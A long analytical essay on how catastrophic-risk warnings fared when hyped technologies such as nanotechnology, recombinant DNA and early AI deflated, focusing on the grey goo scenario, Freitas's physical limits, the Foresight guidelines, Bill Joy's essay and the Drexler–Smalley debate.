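# What happened to catastrophic-risk warnings when earlier hyped technologies deflated

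## The cases, and how a technology's promises and warnings can part ways

Over the past half-century, promoters of several new technologies forecast cures, new industries and large returns, while critics, and sometimes the scientists doing the work, warned that the same technologies could end in disaster. This happened with nanotechnology, genetic engineering, the sequencing of the human genome, synthetic biology and the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI). Each at some point disappointed its strongest believers, as products came late, share prices fell or research money ran out. After such a disappointment, the evidence may have refuted the warning, people may simply have forgotten it, or it may be early because the danger depends on a capability that nobody has built yet. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from outside, because in all of them no disaster has happened and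 the public has stopped talking about one.

### Hype, deflation and warning

Hype means widely repeated promises about a technology that exceed what it can yet do. A promise can be sincere, and can even come true later, and still have been hype when someone made it. Deflation is the fall in expectations, attention or investment that follows when a technology has not met those promises by the time people expected. A catastrophic-risk warning is a public claim that a technology could cause deaths or damage on a global or civilisational scale. The term covers warnings that an engineered microbe will spread around the world, but not warnings that a new drug will harm the patients in a trial.

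Deflation can mean an investment downturn, in which share prices and funding fall, or a capability slowdown, in which technology progresses more slowly than forecast, whatever investors are doing. The British railway mania of the 1840s ended in a downturn without a slowdown. In *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls it the largest technology bubble in history relative to the size of the economy. Shareholders lost heavily, but almost all the lines they had paid for were used, and Britain ended up with a rail network far ahead of any other country's.

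Before the telecoms crash that followed the dotcom boom, companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold every year, when, according to Odlyzko, it was doubling. Several firms went bankrupt and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. Share prices depend on progress relative to what buyers expected, so they can collapse while the technology is advancing very fast.

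Nanotechnology had the opposite combination. Governments were raising their spending on it in the early 2000s, while molecular nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to manufacture things with machines that place molecules with atomic precision, remained theoretical. The products that reached the market were mostly bulk nanomaterials.

Downturns and slowdowns affect each other. Research needs money, so an AI crash would probably push back existing forecasts of human-level AI, according to Transformer. The railway comparison is also weaker for AI than it looks. Track and cable ducts stayed useful for decades after their owners went bankrupt, but companies are building AI data centres to last perhaps three to five years, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer.

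Warnings need a different distinction, between dated and conditional claims. A dated claim is that something will exist or happen by a given time. A conditional claim is that a certain harm is likely if a capability exists. Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, produced one of each in the 1990s. A member of the British body that regulated the field told Nik Brown, a sociologist at the University of York, in an interview that they remembered thinking the technique was "just around the corner" (Brown 2003, *Hope Against Hype*). That loosely dated claim was wrong. The animal studies went poorly, and the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, almost overnight.

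The conditional claim was that if surgeons put animal organs into people, a disease might jump from donor to host. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) lists this among the main disputes over the technique. Imutran's collapse had no bearing on whether the claim was true. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted a pig's heart into a living man, and they later detected DNA from a pig virus in his blood. The virus spread to nobody else, but the transplant had met the claim's condition, some two decades after the investors left. Most public warnings attach a date to a condition, and how much a missed date should count against the rest of the warning is a separate question.

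### Why promises run ahead and then come due

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts about a technology affect its development. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that hype is "necessary to get a hearing". When a technology is new, nobody can yet show that it works, several fields are competing for the same grants and investors, and a cautious forecast tends to lose to a bold one.

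Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe what happens next as a cycle. Someone makes a promise, at first a vague picture of a possible world. Funders and researchers turn it into more specific requirements, which define a protected space, meaning a budget and a project that let research continue before the technology has been shown to work. The results feed into a revised promise, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds, the gap between promise and performance may or may not close.

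If the gap stays open, support can collapse suddenly. Brown takes the explanation from Harro van Lente, whose research in the early 1990s set out much of this theory. As problems accumulate, a technology's advocates have to promote it harder to answer each new doubt. The effort of keeping expectations high grows until nobody can sustain it. Support then collapses, people look for someone to blame, and many of those involved move to a new field that has not yet disappointed anyone. On this account, a sudden deflation is better evidence of how a field raised its money than of whether the technology will eventually work.

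The people who believed the promise bear the losses. Iceland's government backed a plan for the company deCODE to use the population's genetic records, and many Icelanders bought shares before the company was listed. Brown reports that by autumn 2002 those shares had lost more than 90% of their original value.

In the theory, warnings are mostly the reverse side of promises. Brown writes that risk and opportunity are "the flip sides of hyperbolic expectations" and inflate each other equally. This makes sense, because a promise of a cure and a warning of a plague both assume that the technology will be powerful, and anyone who stops believing in its power loses interest in both. Warnings would then deflate along with promises, whether or not the warnings were right.

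The "equally" is harder to accept. Borup and Konrad, surveying nanotechnology a year after Brown's paper, found that threats and risks had so far played a minor role in the field's expectations, although their part was growing. Drexler had published the term "grey goo" in 1986 for a scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world. The idea had thus been in circulation for eighteen years without shaping much of what researchers and funders expected. Borup and Konrad looked at professional expectations, not newspapers or novels, which may account for part of the difference. Still, their finding suggests that a warning can circulate in different places from the promise and reach different people.

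Investors check a promise against its milestones because their money depends on it. A warning about a rare disaster has no milestones or investors, so it can lapse without anyone checking whether it was wrong. This is an inference from how promises work, and sociologists have studied promises far more closely than warnings.

Memory adds a further difficulty. Brown and Michael distinguish between remembering how people once pictured the future and using those memories in arguments about what comes next. They also note that people tend to redefine old expectations to fit what happened. Someone who says today that the fears about genetic engineering were always foolish, or always sensible, may be doing this. Statements made at the time are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

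### The limits of the hype cycle

The best-known picture of deflation is the hype cycle, a chart that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced in 1995. Expectations rise after a triggering event to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Pollock and Williams, in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, explain that Fenn first meant the chart to caution corporate buyers against adopting too soon. They also point out that, unlike an ordinary boom-and-bust curve, it includes a recovery.

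The weak point of Gartner's hype cycle is the recovery it predicts after disappointment. Gartner itself says that some innovations "fall off along the way". Borup and colleagues objected that the chart makes technological change look too linear. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the reports did not fit it consistently. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted. For example, hopes for a single product can collapse while confidence in the wider field holds.

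*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) makes the boldest attempt at numbers, extending an earlier exercise by the investor Michael Mullany. It tracks technologies through Gartner's charts over time and estimates that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. Cloud computing rose without a bust, while carbon nanotubes attracted excitement and then faded. These figures are uncertain because they rest on Gartner's judgement of where each technology stood, the same material that Dedehayir and Steinert found inconsistent, and because technologies that have not recovered may still do so.

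The chart is a poor guide for judging a warning. Readers will expect every disappointing technology to recover, along with its dangers, if they trust the curve, or dismiss both the technology and the warning if they are impressed by the six-in-ten figure. The record better fits Borup and Konrad's looser description, in which expectations may grow again after a collapse, in nearly the same form or a changed one, and the same field can collapse more than once.

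### Five technologies compared

The dates in the table are approximate, because money and attention seldom peak together.

| Technology | The warning | Money or attention peaked | It fell | What became of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Self-copying machines consume the living world (grey goo) | Early 2000s | Attention from the later 2000s; public funding held up longer | Leading researchers disowned it; nearer hazards replaced it |
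| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Altered microbes escape and spread disease | Concern in the mid-1970s; investment around 1980 | Concern from the late 1970s; investment in the early 1980s | Scientists tested it; regulators relaxed the rules |
| The human genome | Employers and insurers discriminate by genes | 2000 | 2000 to 2002 | Became law |
| Synthetic biology (designing and building DNA and organisms) | Someone makes a dangerous pathogen from DNA bought to order | 2021 | From 2022 | Became checks on DNA orders, which outlasted the slump |
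| AI before 2010 | Machines surpass people and escape their control | 1960s, and again in the 1980s | 1970s, and again around 1990 | Fell silent, then came back |

The genome row is the only one without a catastrophic warning, because genetic discrimination would have been a serious injustice but not a threat to civilisation. It is still a useful comparison because it shows what can happen to a warning when the harm is specific enough for a legislature to prohibit.

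Warnings about a technology can arise before investors become enthusiastic, as they did with recombinant DNA. Molecular biologists publicly called for a pause on some experiments in 1974, six years before Genentech, the first prominent company in the field, sold shares to the public. Alarm was already subsiding when the money arrived.

A technology can disappoint because it never works, or because it works but brings less than people hoped. Recombinant DNA worked. Bacteria carrying a human gene were making insulin for diabetics by the early 1980s, and the method became routine in laboratories across the world. Investors had some bad years, but the feared epidemic never appeared. The human genome project also produced its sequence, though the medicines came more slowly than the speeches had suggested. A slump cannot explain what happened to the warnings in cases like these, and grouping them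 with molecular nanotechnology, whose machines never arrived, leads to the wrong lesson about one or the other. Decades of use without harm are evidence against a warning that a capability would cause it, but if the capability never arrives, the warning remains untested.

Even the stronger kind of evidence can mislead, because people often act on warnings. Early recombinant DNA experiments took place under containment rules that the warning had prompted, so the quiet first years don't by themselves show how dangerous uncontrolled work would have been. The later years, after regulators loosened the rules, are better evidence.

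The selection of cases is also biased, and careful study of each one cannot correct this. In all five, the worst predicted disaster did not happen. A technology that had caused a global catastrophe would not be on a list of technologies that disappointed. The cases can therefore show how warnings fade, change or return, but not how often such warnings come true.

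## How the grey goo warning was built

The grey goo warning grew out of a proposal for a new kind of factory that had to copy itself to be useful. Both the promise of abundance and the danger to the living world came from that requirement.

### The assembler

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) treats technology as the arranging of atoms. Atoms can make up soil, air and water or, in a different arrangement, ripe strawberries. Existing methods, from chipping flint to machining aluminium, move huge numbers of atoms at once. Drexler proposed a machine, the assembler, that would place them one at a time or in small groups.

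*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of self-copying designs, reprints Drexler's description of the assembler. It is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the arm, a device reads a molecular tape, much as old machines read punched paper, and the bumps on the tape control where the arm moves and which tool it carries. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy and building material. The arm presses each piece into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler estimated that the arm could place a million pieces a second. He argued that some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second, and that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could move back and forth fifty million times as fast.

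At a million atoms a second, a single assembler would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Useful output requires vast numbers of assemblers, and the practical way to get them is for assemblers to build more assemblers. Drexler therefore described a larger machine, a replicator, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. He estimated that it would contain fewer than 150 million atoms and assumed a billion to leave a wide margin.

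If replicators supply the factories, a product costs little more than its raw materials and energy. Drexler and his co-authors later imagined very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and goods that cost no more than wood. The same machine would be dangerous if it could find its own materials and energy outdoors, because nothing in the design would limit its numbers. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". He added a qualification, "at least if we make no preparation". *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), quoted the warning at length. The warning was conditional on replicators existing, being able to live on ordinary organic matter and meeting no defence.

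### The replication sum

Drexler imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Working at a million atoms a second, it would copy its billion atoms in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. Each copy would also make copies, so the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion.

These 69 billion machines would be almost invisible. If the atoms are mostly carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the ten-hour population weighs a little over a milligram. The population reaches a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, consistent with Drexler's statement that this would take less than a day. It reaches the mass of the Earth about 20 hours later, after about 138 doublings.

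The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a copy always takes 1,000 seconds, however many machines are at work. For that to hold, every replicator, including those buried inside the mass, must have unlimited feedstock and energy within reach and some way to get rid of its heat. Even in the example's bottle, a kilogram of chemicals would run out after about fifteen hours, before the machines weighed a ton. A population that has used up its surroundings can grow only at its edges, which is far slower than doubling.

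### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, replaced these assumptions with physical estimates in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" was his term for eating the environment.

He began with a more dangerous machine than Drexler's. It had about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. He took the mass of all living things as 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23% is carbon, so the largest possible mass of diamond-like machines is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the population grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 100 seconds. Conversion of the biosphere from a single machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms then takes

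100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or about two hours. This is the ideal case, and each limit he considered makes it slower.

The machines could not consume the planet itself, because ordinary rock has about a thousandth of the carbon concentration of living matter and provides far too little energy to run them. The most they could consume is the carbon in the biosphere, roughly a five-billionth of the mass of the Earth. Shortages of other elements could also slow them. The designs then on paper needed so much sulphur relative to the supply that copying might take up to 41 times as long, although a designer could probably reduce the need for it. Machines drifting on the wind from one release point would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released them at a million points would cut this to 40 minutes.

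Waste heat is the strictest limit. Half of all the machines are built in the last doubling, so Freitas asked how fast that doubling could run if the Earth had to radiate the heat into space. His formula for the shortest possible time is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S),

where E is the heat released, R the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature and S the sunlight it already absorbs. The remaining two symbols are the surface's emissivity ε, which measures how well it radiates, and a physical constant, σ. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product wastes about 100 million joules, which makes E about 5 × 10²³ joules. In this simple model sunlight alone keeps the Earth at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin it can shed about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives, and at that rate the last doubling takes about 20 months.

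His headline figure is twenty months for an outbreak that warms the planet by about 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection. He also estimated that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as its final doubling, so by his own numbers twenty months is too short. A faster outbreak would be hotter and easier to detect, and even at the boiling point of water the last doubling would take around 12 days. An outbreak slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would take many years, and people could still find it by sampling soil, sea and air. It would also have to outpace regrowth, which he thought meant destroying between 0.4% and 10% of global biomass every year.

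These results depend heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had suggested that replicators could in theory waste a thousandth as much energy. At that efficiency, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment's water. Freitas replied that no known design came near this. His reassurance therefore applies better to the first replicators engineers might build than to later ones, which might be more efficient.

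He also described a case in which heat is not the main constraint. Solar-powered "grey dust", built from elements in the air, could multiply in the atmosphere until, two days after release, it was thick enough to block the sun. It would grow from 1% of that density to the full amount in only about the last three and a half hours, though better dust monitors might detect it much sooner. To clean it up, he imagined a million launch sites, each sending up 88 kilograms of tiny robots that could not copy themselves and that together would carry a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about a day.

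Such defences would need molecular nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, and somebody would have to build them beforehand. Freitas recommended starting with what governments could do in 2000: an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth by satellite, and a long research programme on countermeasures. He exempted computer simulations from the moratorium.

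Freitas's paper also shifted the warning from accidents to deliberate construction. Drexler had written that the catastrophe could come from a simple laboratory accident. Freitas thought a machine able to eat all kinds of living matter would be so hard to design that it was very unlikely to arise by accident alone.

Readers who took grey goo seriously welcomed Freitas's figures more than his reassurance. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, an email to a discussion list, Hal Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing hard figures to a debate "too often" about generalities, then listed a number of concerns. A reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected on different grounds. Molecular manufacturing would first produce better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons, so the world might destroy itself before anybody could release a replicator. The writer argued that even if every line of Freitas's paper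 was correct, it did not establish a safe path to nanotechnology. That is a fair point about policy, though it no longer concerns grey goo.

### Rules for machines that did not exist

Drexler started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules, and Drexler took part. Its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version of the rules on 14 June 2000.

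The central rule in the Foresight Institute guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Several design rules serve this aim:

- A device should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- It may need instructions broadcast from outside before it can copy itself.
- It should encrypt its own blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan, which prevents machines from evolving.
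- It should carry a built-in expiry date, and replication systems should leave an audit trail.

These rules separate the promised benefits from the danger. Cheap manufacturing needs machines that copy themselves in a factory, but those machines don't have to survive and feed outside it, as grey goo would. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* later extended the argument to medicine. Doctors could use devices made in a controlled plant, which would be simpler and more efficient than devices that also had to reproduce inside a patient. Drexler made a related case for manufacturing in a 2004 paper, which the Foresight Institute publicised in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004).

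Safe designs do not stop someone from building an unsafe one. The guidelines relied mainly on voluntary compliance, and the participants declined to endorse any treaty. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Their model was the American rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. But those rules governed experiments that biologists were already doing. In 2000 nobody had a replicator to which the Foresight rules could apply, so complying took no effort and did not show whether the rules would work. The version published six years later, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), was still a draft.

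### Joy's essay

Until 2000 this discussion took place mostly among people who expected molecular nanotechnology to work. Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and a principal author of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, brought it to a much larger audience with his essay in the April issue of *Wired*. On 13 March, three days after the Nasdaq share index reached its dotcom peak, the reporter John Markoff (2000) described him as "an unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry.

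Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in one warning because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but one robot can become many. He was equally worried about who would have access. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Companies were developing them for profit, so governments could not confine the work to secret laboratories.

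Drexler had proposed an "active shield", an immune system of nanomachines that would protect the biosphere. Joy rejected it because the shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body. The only realistic alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, in which societies would limit the development of technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty against them. He admitted that verification would be much harder for commercial research and would reduce privacy somewhat.

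Combining the three technologies strengthened Joy's warning in one respect, since it would hold if any of them proved as dangerous as he feared. But the best-known scenario, grey goo, came from the technology with the least working hardware. A sceptic could dismiss the nanomachine scenario and think the whole essay had been answered, even though engineered pathogens did not depend on assemblers.

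Some of the early attention went to a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that Joy had quoted on human dependence on machines. Sensationalists seized on it, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). Joy complained that people who knew about the dangers told him his arguments were "old hat".

Ralph Merkle, a colleague of Drexler's, gave prepared comments on Joy's essay at a Stanford symposium on 1 April, and Freitas cited the essay as the reason a quantitative analysis was needed. Freitas's moratorium was in effect a narrow form of relinquishment, limited to foraging replicators. The Foresight Institute invited Joy to a session on its guidelines in May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The disagreement was therefore smaller than the essay suggests. Both sides accepted that free-living replicators would be intolerable,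 but they differed over whether to forbid the research or regulate the designs.

Joy's essay had a larger effect on people outside the field. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits it with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. Michael Crichton took up the theme in his novel *Prey* (2002), in which nanomachines are the villains. The law-review article *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* refers readers to a sceptical review of the novel by the physicist Freeman Dyson, "The Future Needs Us!"

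### The dates

Drexler's replication calculation gives the speed of an outbreak but not the year the first replicator would appear. Freitas's paper and the Foresight guidelines contain no forecast of that date either. Freitas wrote of the "early and intermediate years" of molecular nanotechnology without dating them.

Joy added dates to the warning. In 2000 he wrote that the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020. He expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, to mature quickly and become enormously lucrative within the decade, bringing more investment into all nanotechnology. He also thought computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030.

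Joy's account of how he reached the assembler date shows that he had little evidence for it. He had spoken about the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he worked on other things for about ten years. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. Joy went back to *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how much of its section on dangers he had forgotten. His concern had faded when he stopped believing in the technology and returned when he believed in it again, much as Brown's account of promises and risks would predict. But a molecule that works as a switch is far simpler than a machine that can build a copy of itself, and Joy gives no argument in the essay for how the first would lead to the second within twenty years.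 In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley was already arguing that assemblers could not be built at all.

Molecular electronics had not become a lucrative industry by 2010, and no one had built an assembler by 2020. It is too early to judge the forecast of intelligent robots by 2030.

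## How leading nanotechnologists disowned the warning

When Joy published his essay in April 2000, the word nanotechnology had two meanings. Drexler's followers meant manufacturing by molecular machines. Most physicists and chemists who used the word meant research on anything between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). That January, President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a multibillion-dollar federal research programme whose money went to the physicists and chemists. Over the next six years, the best known of these scientists told the public that the machines in the grey goo warning could not exist, and Drexler himself came to call the scenario a distraction.

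### How the word changed hands

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, reconstructed how scientists took over the word "nanotechnology". They interviewed 16 people and read 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 news items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper stories. Until the late 1990s most newspapers used Drexler's meaning, often in reviews of science fiction. But in 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory had defined the field by size in a call for funding, which let chemists use an exciting word without accepting Drexler's assembler.

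Richard Smalley of Rice University became the main advocate of the scientists' meaning of "nanotechnology." He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field in 1991, and he gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997.

Drexler's promises also helped win funding for nanotechnology. Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was one way to get politicians excited about the neglected subjects. At a congressional hearing in June 1999, Smalley promised "a golden new era". In his speech, Clinton recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, which Drexler also treated as the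 origin of his idea. Public funding for nanotechnology in the United States and the European Union grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005.

The scientists had borrowed the promise, so they found it hard to escape the warning attached to it. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and researchers knew the public could turn against nanotechnology too. At first they shrugged off Joy's essay. By November 2000 they were fighting back, and the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

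Sociologists call this boundary work, meaning scientists' efforts to mark some claims and people as outside real science. Granqvist and Laurila found that it worked only in part. It kept Drexler's circle out of the NNI's funding, but researchers still described nanotechnology as revolutionary, and chemists used the term self-replication for their own processes. Lay readers could not easily tell the researchers' vision from Drexler's, which persisted among the public.

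### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley went further than Block and argued that the machines were impossible. In September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American. The article's subtitle gave "never" as the "simple answer" to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive.

Smalley had two objections. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that perhaps five to fifteen atoms around the one being moved affect one another's bonds, and a machine in complete control of the reaction would need an arm for each of them. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to all fit into a space about a nanometre across. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an arm has to attract an atom to grip it, so the atom will often stay on the arm when it should move to the product. Smalley considered both problems unavoidable.

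Smalley denied that anyone could ever build self-replicating nanomachines, so he didn't need limits like Freitas's on how fast they could spread. If he was right, the Foresight guidelines and Joy's call for relinquishment were both pointless.

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and five colleagues published a rebuttal later in 2001. They pointed out that many reactions have only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip holds the other, and experimenters had already moved and bonded molecules this way with the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle is sharp enough to push individual atoms. Drexler's group accepted that some reactions would suffer from sticky fingers, but said a designer could avoid them. They also gave a counterexample, the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells. It joins molecular parts in a programmed order with atomic precision and suffers from neither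 problem.

The ribosome is a good answer to the claim that both problems are fundamental, but much weaker evidence for Drexler's factory. Ribosomes make only proteins and work in water, while Drexler wanted to make diamond without water.

The objections were older than the NNI, which weakens the idea that Smalley's side invented them to protect a budget. In a 1997 interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a scientist already named fat fingers and sticky fingers as the obstacles to a universal assembler, and affectionately called the people pursuing it "a fan club". Money can better explain why the argument became so public after 2000.

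### Alarm outside the laboratories

Crichton's *Prey* went on sale in late 2002 with a first printing of almost 1.6 million copies. A related article appeared in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 36 million. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on the social effects of technology, published *The Big Down*, a report that drew on the same fears. Prince Charles then asked questions about nanotechnology, and the British press ran stories about grey goo.

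Journalists could cite Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, as a respectable scientist who would not rule out grey goo. The Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* noted that he had just written in a book that the scenario broke no known physical law. Prince Charles soon distanced himself from the idea, saying in a July 2004 newspaper article that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet.

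The ETC Group complained that the industry had answered the "royal concerns" by treating every problem as distant or as science fiction, when companies and regulators were already mishandling nanoparticles. Industry and scientists had a reason to lump worries about nanoparticles together with worries about self-replicating robots, since ridiculing the robots could make other worries look foolish too.

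In April 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, testified at a congressional hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Granqvist and Laurila found that long-term dangers dominated the hearing and drew attention away from the more immediate hazards that the chemist Vicki Colvin raised. In December the NNI held a large workshop on the same subject, and no futurists took part.

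### The letters of December 2003

Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. In his introduction to them, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) wrote that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because Smalley also believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

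Drexler's opening letter accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. Drexler said an assembler would position reactive molecules, not grip their atoms separately. "Like enzymes and ribosomes", he wrote, it neither had nor needed fingers. Smalley had said that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the NNI should go forward. Drexler replied that he had always argued for vigorous research because of the dangers, and that false reassurance would expose Smalley's colleagues to a backlash.

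Smalley apologised for any offence and took the letter as agreement that a machine with fingers would never work. He added that controlling a reactive molecule would take even more fingers than controlling one atom, because the molecule contains several atoms. If an assembler worked as enzymes do, he asked, where would it get the enzymes, how would it select the right one, and how would it notice that one was damaged?

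Smalley's main challenge was that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not build anything unstable in water, such as steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of precise chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler had cited enzymes as evidence that precise chemistry needs no fingers, not as proposed components. His second letter said that the factory would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanorobots. Conveyors would carry molecular parts to computer-controlled arms, which would press them together without any solvent. The arms would keep two reactive molecules aligned, and away from anything else they might react with, while thermal vibration made them collide more than a trillion times a second. Chemical groups mounted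 beside the reaction site could reproduce some effects of a solvent or catalyst. If the set-up yielded the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose a different product. Drexler referred Smalley to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the calculations.

Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and an arm can push in only a few directions. He argued that steering all of them takes something very much like an enzyme, which would again require a liquid. He thought very few reactions would work reliably by Drexler's method, and he took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea could not work.

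Smalley closed with an account of a talk he gave to about 700 pupils near Houston. They had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he had read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in explaining that there would be no such monster. Thirty prize essays by self-described nanogeeks are a poor sample of children's views. Whether children were scared also has no bearing on whether the machines could exist, although their fear probably explains much of why Smalley wanted to end the debate.

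### What the letters settled

Drexler had the stronger argument about the "fingers" needed to control a reaction. Smalley wrote in 2001 that each atom near the reaction would need its own arm, but in 2003 he accepted that enzymes, which have no such arms, do precise chemistry. Enzymes can work without them because atoms already bonded to their neighbours hold one another in place.

Smalley also overstated enzymes' need for water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. This does not help Drexler much, because those enzymes do not make metals or silicon either. Drexler's better reply was that chemists already make diamond, metals, semiconductors and carbon nanotubes from solutions and hot gases, without enzymes. The bonds can therefore form outside water, but this does not show that an arm can form them one at a time, in chosen places and without mistakes.

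On damage and repair, Drexler answered that his factories could deal with faulty parts by having spares, as ordinary factories do. That is a reasonable principle, but he had no detailed machine design to which anyone could apply it.

Drexler never answered the question about the list of reactions. He could cite computer studies of individual steps by Merkle and others. But a machine that copies itself needs reactions for every part of itself, including the tips of its own tools, and nobody had shown that a set of workable reactions covered all of them. Drexler proposed to begin with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution and use them to build machines with better control, but nobody had demonstrated the first step of that sequence either.

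Smalley's argument also had a gap. To justify "never", he needed to show why no set of reactions could be large enough. He offered his expert judgement as a chemist that the set would be short. That may well be correct, but he gave no calculation that others could check.

The two men were also arguing about different things. Bueno (2004), in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate*, traced the quarrel to differences over the goals and methods of nanotechnology and over what an assembler is. Smalley pictured a small free-floating robot, the machine that grey goo requires, while Drexler was by then defending a factory. Drexler now disagreed with Smalley about the robot less than either man's tone suggests.

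### The question Congress left out

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law on 3 December, two days after the magazine printed the letters. It gave the NNI a statutory basis and ordered two special studies from the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science.

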